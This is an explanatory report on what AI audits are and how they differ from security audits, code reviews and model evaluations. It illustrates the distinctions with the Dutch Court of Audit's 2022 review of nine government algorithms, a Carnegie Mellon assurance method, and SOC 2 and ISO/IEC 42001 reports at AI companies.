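# What an AI audit is and how it differs from a security audit, a code review and a model evaluation

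## What counts as an audit, and the words around it

An AI audit is a systematic review of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation behind it, in which an independent reviewer gathers evidence and judges it against stated criteria. Auditing is routine in finance, health care and food safety, but it is new to AI. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the research field to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*. Since then, New York City and the European Union have written audits of automated systems into law, and people now use the word "audit" for very different kinds of work.

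A bank that uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants could have it examined by four kinds of reviewer, each with different findings. A security auditor checks who can access the model and its data, and might find that a contractor who left in the spring can still log in. A code reviewer, a programmer who didn't write the program, reads it line by line and might find that it treats monthly income as yearly income. A model evaluator measures how well the model predicts who will repay, and might find that it does well overall but badly for applicants under 25. An AI auditor considers all of this and also how the bank runs the model, including where the data came from, who approved the launch, who watches the results, and what happens when a refused applicant complains. The AI auditor then compares the findings with a written standard, such as lending law or the bank's own policy,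 and states whether the bank meets it.

The model could be well guarded, free of bugs and accurate, and so pass the other reviews, but fail the audit because the bank had no right to use the training data or no record of who signed off. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, gives a broad list of questions auditors should ask. They include whether the system suits the setting where people actually use it, whether the data are of adequate provenance, quality and breadth, and whether consumers and workers had a say in the system's development. Auditors should also ask whether someone inside the company with real authority, and no direct part in building or running the system, reviews it, and whether the documents allow an outsider to answer the other questions.

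### The parts of an audit

Accountants have long had rules for exercises like this, which fall outside financial accounts. The rules appear in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard. According to its full title, the standard covers assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information". An accountant who examined the lending model under these rules would therefore be doing an assurance engagement, and might never call it an audit.

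Under the standard, the responsible party is whoever answers for the thing under review, in this case the bank. The practitioner, or auditor, collects the evidence and reaches the conclusion. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, perhaps a regulator, an investor or a consumer group. The engaging party is whoever hires the auditor, which may or may not be the bank. The audit is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the responsible party. The standard does not cover consulting work, in which an expert advises the bank on improving its model.

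The subject matter is what someone measures, such as the model's behaviour or the bank's controls over it. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the bank measures the subject matter and publishes a statement that its model meets its fair-lending policy, and the auditor checks that statement for material errors. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter.

Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and the standard requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The users of the report must also be able to see them. These requirements are hard to meet for AI. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found expectations as vague as a set of named principles and as precise as a numerical threshold. "The model treats applicants fairly" is too vague to audit against because fairness has more than one definition.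 One requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, while another requires that an applicant's score would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group. As Mökander and colleagues note, definitions like these can exclude one another, so somebody has to make a moral or political choice between them before the auditor can begin.

Evidence must be sufficient (enough in quantity) and appropriate (good enough in quality). The auditor must state the conclusion in a written report. If the client wants to restrict the work so tightly that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion, the auditor must not accept it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

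### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives its readers, and it can be reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the bank's model complies with the policy." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion in the negative, such as "nothing has come to light to suggest that the bank's statement is materially wrong." A hurried reader may take these conclusions to be equivalent, but the negative one gives much less assurance.

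Limited and reasonable assurance require different work from the auditor. Suppose the bank runs a monthly check that compares approval rates across groups. For limited assurance, the auditor considers how the bank prepared its figures and investigates further wherever an error seems likely. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the controls behind the figures and do more than ask staff whether the monthly check exists. If the auditor's conclusion relies on that check, they must test whether it has been working.

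A grade of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. They also warn of an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors work to a narrower mandate. At the lower levels of their scale, an auditor can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception by the company.

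### Internal, external and third-party auditors

Papers on AI audits agree that it matters who the auditor is, but they label auditors differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by whether they work for the organisation, work for hire, or have no such tie. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has any contractual relationship with the target, even if it is an outside firm that a law describes as independent. An accounting firm hired to audit a bank is therefore "external" in Cen and Alur's paper but "internal" in Birhane and colleagues' paper.

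| | The bank's own audit team | A firm the bank hires | A newspaper the bank did not hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Mökander and colleagues | internal | external | external |

Brundage and colleagues use "third party" for independent outsiders, but still worry about arrangements in which the audited company pays them. This report also uses the term broadly, to mean a reviewer from outside both the developer and its customers, whoever pays, so the source of payment has to be established separately in each case.

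These labels reflect a trade-off between access and independence. The bank's own team can read anything, but its members depend on the bank for their careers, and managers can ignore a finding that threatens revenue. The newspaper is independent of the bank but sees very little, and it may face retaliation after it publishes, a risk that Birhane and colleagues raise for auditors without a contract. A hired firm has some of the internal team's access and some of its dependence on the bank. NTIA also notes a concern pressed by industry commenters that forcing companies to publish their self-assessments may make those assessments less thorough. The agency still concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

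### Competing definitions

Published definitions of an AI audit differ on what an audit requires. The entry in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria". The criteria are essential to this definition, and the reader must be able to see them. The entry is inconsistent about independence. It acknowledges that organisations can audit their own systems, but the next sentence reserves the word for independent evaluations, to distinguish audits from other evaluations.

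Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. A team inside the company qualifies if it is properly separate from the engineers who built the system. The aim determines what counts as an audit. When Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, they left out papers that examined fairness or safety in the abstract and included some work that never used the word audit. On this view, if two researchers ran identical tests on the lending model but only one meant the result to inform a judgement about it, only that researcher would have done an audit. This definition partly captures why people want audits, but it makes the category depend on intentions, which a reader of the final report may struggle to check.

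Brundage and colleagues build their definition from the vocabulary of assurance. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and provides assurance that stated information is accurate or that applicable standards are being met. Their paper also offers the tidiest scheme for the neighbouring words:

- **Verification** is checking whether one specific claim or commitment is true. The bank states that its model ignores postcodes; the auditor inspects the inputs and confirms it.
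- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures or characterises a property of a model, a system or an organisation. The auditor works out how often the model wrongly rejects people who would have repaid.
- **Assessment** is the umbrella term for either activity or both. An audit is one kind of assessment.

They want auditors of frontier developers to check the company's own claims and also measure the company against outside standards. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before releasing a system, an auditor can verify the claim, but nobody learns anything useful from it. Outside standards give the auditor something firmer to measure against.

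*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) has the least demanding definition. It treats an audit as a formalised evaluation of an AI model or system, carried out systematically by an organisation rather than ad hoc by an individual. That organisation can be the developer. The evaluation is the underlying test, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) or red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave). The paper therefore uses "evaluation" for a component of an audit, whereas NTIA uses it as an umbrella term that includes audits.

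The American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) call this an audit in *Can AI be Auditable?*, and it fits the definition that Birhane and colleagues give because the newsroom was independent, examined a specific target and aimed to hold someone to account. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, require "deep, secure access to non-public information" for an audit of a frontier developer. Applying that requirement to all AI systems would exclude much of the journalism and academic research that first made AI auditing known, but without it, a few weeks of outside testing could pass as an audit of a frontier developer whose riskiest systems may never be released.

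### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access to a model limits the evidence they can gather. With black-box access, the auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs, but not what happens in between. For the lending model, this means inventing applicants and recording their scores. That is enough to answer some questions, such as whether the score changes when only the applicant's sex is changed. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the inside of the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Gray-box access is partial, and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers before it produces one.

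Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access to a model's internals lets auditors mount stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further) to see what it can be made to do. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests. These materials help an auditor scrutinise how the developer worked and decide where to look.

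Cen and Alur defend black-box access, but only as a minimum. An auditor who sees only the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture cannot tell how the finished system behaves, because many different models can share any of these. Tests on the trained model provide evidence about the system that applicants will face. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well.

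They also concede that crash tests don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In their example, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists did not discover until 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective early on might have made the company justify it.

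Researchers still disagree about how much access auditors should have beyond the minimum. Cen and Alur consider full access often unnecessary. They argue that auditors who want one procedure for many systems cannot tailor it to each, and that any additional access puts trade secrets and personal data at risk. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what auditors will miss without full access. On either view, readers of an audit need to know what access the auditor had, and they cannot learn this from the labels alone. "White-box" access typically excludes the training data in Cen and Alur's usage but includes it in the glossary of Brundage and colleagues. Mökander and colleagues, who borrow an older typology, use the term for access that extends to a company's facilities, documents and staff.

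### Governance, model and application audits

Large language models make it harder to decide what to audit, because one company usually trains the model and many others build products on it. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a loan assistant that runs on a language model rented from an AI company. Mökander and colleagues propose that auditors work at three levels.

A governance audit examines the AI company. The auditor reviews its procedures and quality management, compiles a record of how it developed the model, and identifies who is responsible for what. This audit requires the deepest access, and the full report normally goes only to the company's management and directors.

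A model audit examines the language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker can extract training data from it. This is difficult because nobody yet knows what the model will be used for. One of the tests they discuss, TruthfulQA, scores a model on 817 questions from 38 domains, but they caution that even a strong score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field (consumer lending, for example).

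An application audit examines the bank's assistant. The auditor asks whether its purpose is lawful, whether it fits the uses the AI company intended for the model, and how it affects the people who deal with it, before launch and continuously afterwards. Black-box access and public documents are often enough. Mökander and colleagues want the results, or at least a summary, to be public.

Audits at each level catch things that the others miss. An auditor who has only the language model can say little about whether a refusal is unlawful discrimination, because that depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Examining only the bank's assistant won't reveal how the AI company sourced its training data. The scheme therefore passes results between levels. Application auditors use the limitations that model auditors record as a checklist, and logs from the applications go back to the company that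 trained the model.

Brundage and colleagues go further towards treating the company as the main object of an audit, at least at the frontier. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the whole. A clean report on a developer's flagship product can mislead because the developer may also have internal research models, previews for partners and special versions for particular customers. Even a single model behaves differently when someone relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool. The argument is persuasive for companies of that kind, but it has less force for a bank with one scoring model, where the part examined is much closer to the whole.

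### A working definition and six questions

In this report, an AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based and independent review of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Other definitions exist, and usage is unsettled on each of the requirements in this one.

On independence, Staufer and colleagues would count a developer's formal tests of its own model as an audit, and Birhane and colleagues would count a review by a separate team in the same company. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with existing rules, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Strictly requiring criteria fixed in advance would exclude some risk audits, even though the open-ended questions may be the useful ones for new technology. The definition sets no minimum for non-public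 access, so a review from outside can count as long as its conclusions stay within what an outsider could learn.

Because the name settles so little, it is more informative to put the same six questions to anything that carries it:

1. Who asked for the review?
2. Who did it?
3. Against what criteria?
4. On what evidence?
5. With what conclusion?
6. What could the reviewer not have seen?

For the lending model, the full answers might be as follows. The regulator ordered the review, and the bank paid an accounting firm to assess its compliance with the fair-lending statute. The firm used a year of decisions, the approval records and interviews with nine employees, and gave limited assurance that the bank complied. It could not have seen how the model treats people who never applied because the bank's advertising didn't reach them.

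Published evaluation reports often leave out details about the evaluators and the access they had. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers who chose and paid the evaluators.

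## The Dutch audit of nine government algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using for tasks including paying benefits, sending out traffic fines, forecasting crime and checking passport photographs. The court is a national audit office that checks how ministers spend public money and run their departments, and it is independent of them. It chose the subject itself, judged the algorithms against criteria it had published the year before, and collected its evidence from inside the organisations, so its work had every part of an AI audit. The court's report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), found that three of the nine algorithms met the basic requirements and six did not.

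Most of the nine algorithms were not what people usually mean by AI. *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the court's full report in Dutch, defines an algorithm as any set of rules that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. The definition covers decision trees that apply the conditions of a benefits law and a police system that learns from past crime. The auditors deliberately included simple systems because these can affect citizens as much as complex ones.

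### From risk to question

National audit offices had few guidelines for auditing algorithms, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* in the journal of INTOSAI, their international organisation. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms either, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote some. It published them in *Understanding algorithms* in January 2021, after a session with about thirty experts and a trial on three algorithms already in use. The auditors drew on existing material where they could, including European privacy law, the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27002 and COBIT, a standard for managing IT.

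The framework the court applied in 2022 contains 63 questions, each paired with a risk. Auditors first establish general facts, such as which work process the algorithm serves, whether it learns from data and whether it acts without a human. These facts determine which questions are relevant. The questions fall under four headings, and a fifth perspective, ethics, applies to all four.

Governance and accountability covers who is responsible for the algorithm and how they keep control of it. One risk is that an organisation depends on outside experts who leave after building the algorithm and take their knowledge with them. The auditor therefore asks whether the organisation has made and recorded agreements with its suppliers, and checks the contract as evidence. A contract that sets no requirements for the algorithm's performance would count against the organisation.

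The largest heading, model and data, has 24 questions and includes testing the model. One risk is that the algorithm does not work as its designers planned, so the auditor asks what checks compare the input with the output. If 10,000 applications go in, the organisation should be able to account for 10,000 results. In 2022 the court found that agencies often skipped this comparison and took the absence of error messages as proof that nothing had gone missing. Other questions concern the quality of the training data, bias, and "target leakage", when the data fed to a model already contain the outcome it is supposed to predict.

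On privacy, auditors mostly check compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One risk is that an organisation collects more personal data than it needs. An auditor can test this by comparing the data fields the system receives with the fields its calculations use. The auditor also asks for the data protection impact assessment, which sets out a system's privacy risks and the organisation's measures against them. The GDPR requires this assessment when those risks are high.

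IT general controls are the basic protections that any computer system needs: access management, controlled software changes, and backups. This is the security part of the audit, and it partly overlaps with the SOC 2 reports that AI companies commission. One risk is that someone gets into the algorithm without permission. The auditor asks whether the organisation changes access rights as soon as an employee leaves or moves to another job, and can check this by comparing the list of active accounts with the staff register.

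The court covered ethics entirely through questions under the framework's other headings, which it linked to four themes (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency). For example, the auditor asks under model and data whether choices in the model's design put particular groups at a disadvantage, and the framework links that question to fairness. Comparing the algorithm's results across groups would help to answer it.

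In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (2025), Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe find a 2024 version of the framework very detailed but incomplete. They object that it does not cover the impact of AI on human rights in general. They would also examine bias separately, instead of under the broad "model and data" heading, and do the same for robustness and safety. The complaint about bias matters less for the 2022 audit, because the court marked bias separately in that audit.

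### Choosing the nine and scoring them

The auditors started from the list of algorithms they had compiled for the 2021 report and added others from press coverage, the national ombudsman, a research institute's inventory and the court's own audit teams. They then picked algorithms that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and that seemed most likely to be used irresponsibly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex techniques. Six of the nine algorithms failed, but the court warns against drawing general conclusions about the government from the results because the auditors had looked for risky algorithms.

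To be audited, an algorithm also had to be in use. This rule excluded a risk model that the Benefits department had used from 2013 until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The court discussed the case in its report but did not score the model.

For each risk, the auditors asked the organisation to explain, with supporting documents, how it limited the risk. They also held interviews and made observations during them. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed it. The organisation then commented on the assessment and could send more documents, after which the auditors scored it again. Letting organisations respond also led to a late correction. The draft report stated that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, but the agency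 showed that it had one, and the court removed the passage.

The auditors scored in three steps:

1. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or not effective.
2. They rated the risk that remained as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk by default, but the auditors could lower the rating if the context or some other safeguard justified it.
3. They decided whether the algorithm met the framework as a whole. A high remaining risk on any one of the main elements was enough to fail it.

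If an agency keeps no record of who can change an algorithm's code, that control is ineffective and the risk starts at high. The auditors might reduce it to medium if the agency can show that a separate team tests every change before it takes effect.

The published results are less detailed than this method. The chart of results covers twelve main elements, such as access management and bias in the data, and uses a single symbol for "medium to high" risk, so a reader can see where an algorithm fell short but often cannot tell how badly.

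### What the auditors found

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Data exchange | Met |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Data exchange | Met |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Met |
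| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for Covid-19 business support | Risk model | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of photographs for identity documents | Image recognition | Not met on several counts |
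| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Search function | Not met on several counts |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Learning algorithm | Not met on several counts |

The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple and belonged to the only three organisations with good IT general controls. The other six did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. A security auditor could therefore have identified the same six organisations, but would have missed much of what was wrong at the police, the migration directorate and the identity office.

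The identity office had outsourced its photo-checking algorithm to a supplier, with no clear agreements in the contract about how the algorithm should work. As a result, the office did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used and could not check whether it still did its job. The office would also have had no way to tell if the algorithm rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often. The court's auditors could usually inspect the models they audited and understand in outline how they worked. The photo-checking algorithm was the one clear black box in the audit because its contract was badly drawn, and a better contract could have made the algorithm possible to inspect.

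Most of the organisations did not check their algorithms for bias, and not all had the expertise to do so. The court concluded that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms, which is weaker than finding bias. The auditors looked at whether each organisation had tested its algorithm. They report using documents, interviews and observation, but mention no tests of their own on the algorithms' results.

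Other reviewers have reported error rates. In February 2026, Dutch inspectors reported on the algorithms that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year to help predict whether someone will reoffend, and found that the system was wrong 20% of the time (DutchNews, 2026). Judges can learn something about the advice in front of them from an error rate, but not from a finding that a bias check is missing. They would also need to know how many of the errors overstated the risk and how many understated it.

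The auditors studied one algorithm, the Enterprise Agency's risk model for Covid-19 support, in its wider setting. The model compared each application with data the government already held, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official with a note on what to check, and the algorithm could not reject anyone on its own. The auditors read documents and interviewed staff at the agency and the ministry to learn how this affected businesses. They do not mention interviewing applicants, who would have known most about how a long wait for the money affected a business.

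### An algorithm that passed and one that failed

The Central Judicial Collection Agency uses an algorithm to address traffic fines. When a camera records an offence by number plate, the algorithm adds the name and address that belong to the plate. These data come from the national vehicle authority. If they are late or wrong, the fine could go to the wrong person.

The framework contains questions about agreements with outside parties and about regular monitoring. The agency showed the auditors a service level agreement, a contract in which the vehicle authority committed to a certain quality of service. The agency also regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The auditors found that it controlled access, software changes and backups well, and that the algorithm used no variables, such as nationality, that could encourage discrimination. They concluded that the algorithm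 met the framework. This was a fairly easy case, since the algorithm looks up facts rather than making predictions.

The police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast where and when there was a high risk of incidents, based on probabilities calculated from historical data. Relying on this data risks a feedback effect. If the police once patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they probably recorded more crime there, and a system trained on those records is likely to direct patrols back to the same neighbourhoods.

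The auditors therefore examined whether the police checked the data and the model for bias, and found that they did not. The police also had no data protection impact assessment. They had collected nationality data that they did not use in the calculations, which broke the rule against collecting more data than the purpose requires. Their IT controls also fell short. CAS failed the audit, although nobody had established whether its forecasts were biased.

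### How the agencies replied

The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, accepted that the verdict was serious and promised to work on the shortcomings. Van Huffelen asked information and privacy officers in the departments whether the agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. All six stayed in use because the government relied on these internal reviews to decide that the gaps found by the external audit were tolerable. In the reply to the court, published as the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), Van Huffelen wrote that the officers' assessments gave enough certainty for the time being.

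The identity office largely agreed with the findings. It had already carried out the missing impact assessment and set requirements for its supplier. The Enterprise Agency had fixed its privacy problem and argued that switching off its algorithm would leave businesses without support during the pandemic. The migration directorate considered the risks of its search function acceptable and expected its IT services to comply fully with the government's security rules by the end of 2022.

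The Benefits department replied that its algorithm ran inside a larger IT environment whose general protections already covered it. The Social Insurance Bank made a similar case, and added that the Algemene Rekenkamer had designed its criteria mainly for self-learning systems, whereas the bank's algorithm followed fixed rules. The court accepts in its report that general protections can be enough if an organisation shows that they apply to the algorithm, but it complained that organisations too often pointed to general measures without showing this.

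The police rejected more of the audit than anyone else. They argued that CAS makes forecasts about areas, not decisions about individuals, so the court was wrong to present it alongside systems that make such decisions. They also objected that the court had applied the GDPR when a separate law, the Police Data Act, governs police data. They had considered an impact assessment and decided that the low risk made it unnecessary. But they agreed to block some data on arrival instead of removing it later in the process, as they had done before.

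The objection about the law is serious, because an audit's findings are not valid if they rest on the wrong criteria. But it affects only the privacy findings. The questions about bias and IT controls do not depend on the GDPR, and CAS would have failed on those alone. The argument about individuals is weaker, since a forecast that sends more patrols to a neighbourhood affects the people who live there. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit repeated that the replies from the police and the migration directorate were worrying and urged the responsible minister to make both address the risks.

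The audit also had some influence on policy. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said it was preparing its own framework for the use of algorithms, based partly on the court's.

### Later audits, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the court published a survey of AI across central government, in which 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had tested. The organisations had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of these, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register and that the police were the largest user.

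The survey was much broader than the 2022 audit, but its evidence was weaker because the organisations described and classified their own systems. They rated 30 as high-risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that they had an incentive to understate the risk, since high-risk systems must meet the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act.

The court returned to individual algorithms in its audit of the government's 2025 accounts, published in May 2026. Customs uses one of them to select checks on strategic goods (goods with possible military uses) that pass through the Netherlands. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) calls for improvements to the algorithm. The court also found it hard to establish how far the checks prevent unwanted use of the goods abroad, and rated the export control policy as only moderate.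 The audit therefore covered both the algorithm and whether the work it supports achieves its purpose.

Customs relies on the Tax Administration to maintain much of its IT, and in the same report the court found that Customs knew too little about the risks of those systems and the measures against them. Four years earlier, in 2022, the court had similarly criticised the identity office and the migration directorate for knowing too little about systems that others managed for them.

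NL Times (2024) reports that the police have dropped CAS. The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has since examined another police algorithm, iTrechter, in its report on the justice ministry. In June 2026 the lower house's digital affairs committee sent the court questions about that report and two others, and the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the questions and answers. Committee members asked how the police check iTrechter for discriminatory bias, and whether the police had explained why they could not let the auditors look into its security.

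### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States have designed a method that covers many of the same topics, for any organisation, public or private. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) call it assurance and distinguish it from an audit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their usage, an audit looks at an AI system's outcomes, usually after launch, and determines what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers how people built the system, can take place at any stage, and is meant to help them improve it.

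The Dutch case doesn't fit this distinction well. The court called its work an audit, carried it out after launch and issued verdicts, yet it examined process far more than outcomes. The difference in purpose is more useful. The court gave parliament a basis for holding ministers to account, whereas Kim and colleagues want assurers to work continuously with a system's stakeholders to reduce its risks. That can improve the system but also brings the assurer closer to consulting, which accountants' rules keep separate from assurance.

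The method has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out what each group of people should do at each stage of the system's life, from the first case for building it to monitoring after launch. An interview protocol lists questions for each group, to check whether its members met those responsibilities. The assurer then uses a "maturity matrix", a scoring guide based on best practice, to rate both the process and its results. This requires examining data, models and experimental results as well as conducting interviews. The assurer reports the findings and recommendations in a standard template.

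Kim and colleagues go further than the Dutch audit in two ways. They want the assurer to consider the roles of everyone involved in the system, including end users and affected communities, so someone applying for housing help could have a voice in the review. They also make the quality of outcomes part of the score, although they do not claim to show that a good process causes good outcomes. However, their standard of independence is lower than the Dutch audit's. They treat anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which could include a colleague from another department.

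The researchers tried the method on two working systems, a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different kinds of organisation and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that assurers need flexibility in how they apply the method and that the timing of a review matters.

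This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the method also ran both trials, so other assurers might not find the same problems. The experts judged how usable and effective the method seemed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger and longer studies are needed. The Dutch framework has had a harder test, because the court applied it to nine organisations that had reason to dispute the results, and several did.

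### Systems without a fixed use

Both methods work best on a system with one job. Dutch auditors first establish which process an algorithm serves, then ask whether it has a defined purpose and whether its data suit that purpose. Kim and colleagues start with the reason for building a system, and each tool in their trial had a specific task.

A general-purpose language model has no such starting point. An official might use the same chatbot to summarise a report and to draft a refusal of benefits, so there is no single set of results to compare across groups. Auditors could carry out an application audit of each use, but they would first have to know about it. NL Times noted that the court's 2024 survey left out civil servants' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT.

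Brand and colleagues argue that auditors need separate guidelines for large language models. Even a complete list of a model's uses in government would omit its other capabilities, such as helping someone write malicious software. Neither the Dutch auditors nor the Carnegie Mellon researchers set out to measure such capabilities, and they had little reason to do so for a tool that matches number plates to addresses.

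## SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at AI companies

An organisation that pays to use a language model usually can't send its own auditors to the company that trained it. Its security staff instead ask for proof that someone else has examined the company, and often receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or both. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company manages its AI work as an international standard requires.

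Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has both. It announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to get it (Anthropic, 2025). It also lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products, along with certification under ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security. Companies normally choose and pay their own reviewers for all of these. Anthropic provides its compliance documents on request, but some other organisations have put complete SOC 2 reports online, which show how the reviews work.

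### What the accountants examine

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Only a firm of certified public accountants can give the opinion in one. The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 fall into five categories:

- **Security:** protection against unauthorised access and damage.
- **Availability:** whether the service is up when customers need it.
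- **Processing integrity:** whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.
- **Confidentiality:** protection of information that the company has promised to keep secret.
- **Privacy:** the handling of personal information.

Every SOC 2 report normally includes security, and the company decides whether to add the other categories. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its report for the year to June 2026 covers every category except processing integrity. If OpenAI had included it, the auditor would probably have checked that requests and answers passed through the system complete and uncorrupted, a check that a chatbot can pass even if it invents a court case. The category is therefore less relevant than it sounds to people who rely on a chatbot's answers.

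The criteria are broad, so each company writes its own controls to meet them. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a useful example because METR reviews AI companies. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. Developers give it information about unreleased models, so it must keep the models' performance, and sometimes their existence, secret. Its controls include giving employees only the access their jobs require and reviewing everyone's access each quarter.

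METR's SOC 2 examination was what accountants call an attestation engagement. METR's management stated in writing that its controls were suitable, and an accounting firm, Insight Assurance, checked the statement and gave reasonable assurance. A SOC 2 examination therefore has an independent reviewer, evidence, criteria and a written conclusion, like an AI audit. But METR chose the categories, described the system and wrote the controls, which gave it considerable influence over what the auditors would test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have more freedom, including the power to define their own criteria and measurements instead of validating the ones a company has picked.

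### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

METR's report is a Type 1, which means the auditors judged the design of the controls on a single date, 1 August 2025. They concluded that the controls would meet the security criteria if METR operated them effectively, but gave no opinion on whether it did. For the access control, an auditor might read the policy, look at how METR had set up its permissions and conclude that a quarterly review would catch mistakes. The auditor would not need to check that METR had carried out the last four reviews.

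For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. OneTrust (2025), a company that sells privacy and AI governance software, has published one covering October 2024 to September 2025. The accounting firm Schellman, which also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, examined security, availability and confidentiality and concluded that OneTrust's controls had operated effectively throughout that period. The report's tables show which controls Schellman tested, how it tested them and what it found, so a reader can see more of the evidence than in the Dutch audit's chart of results.

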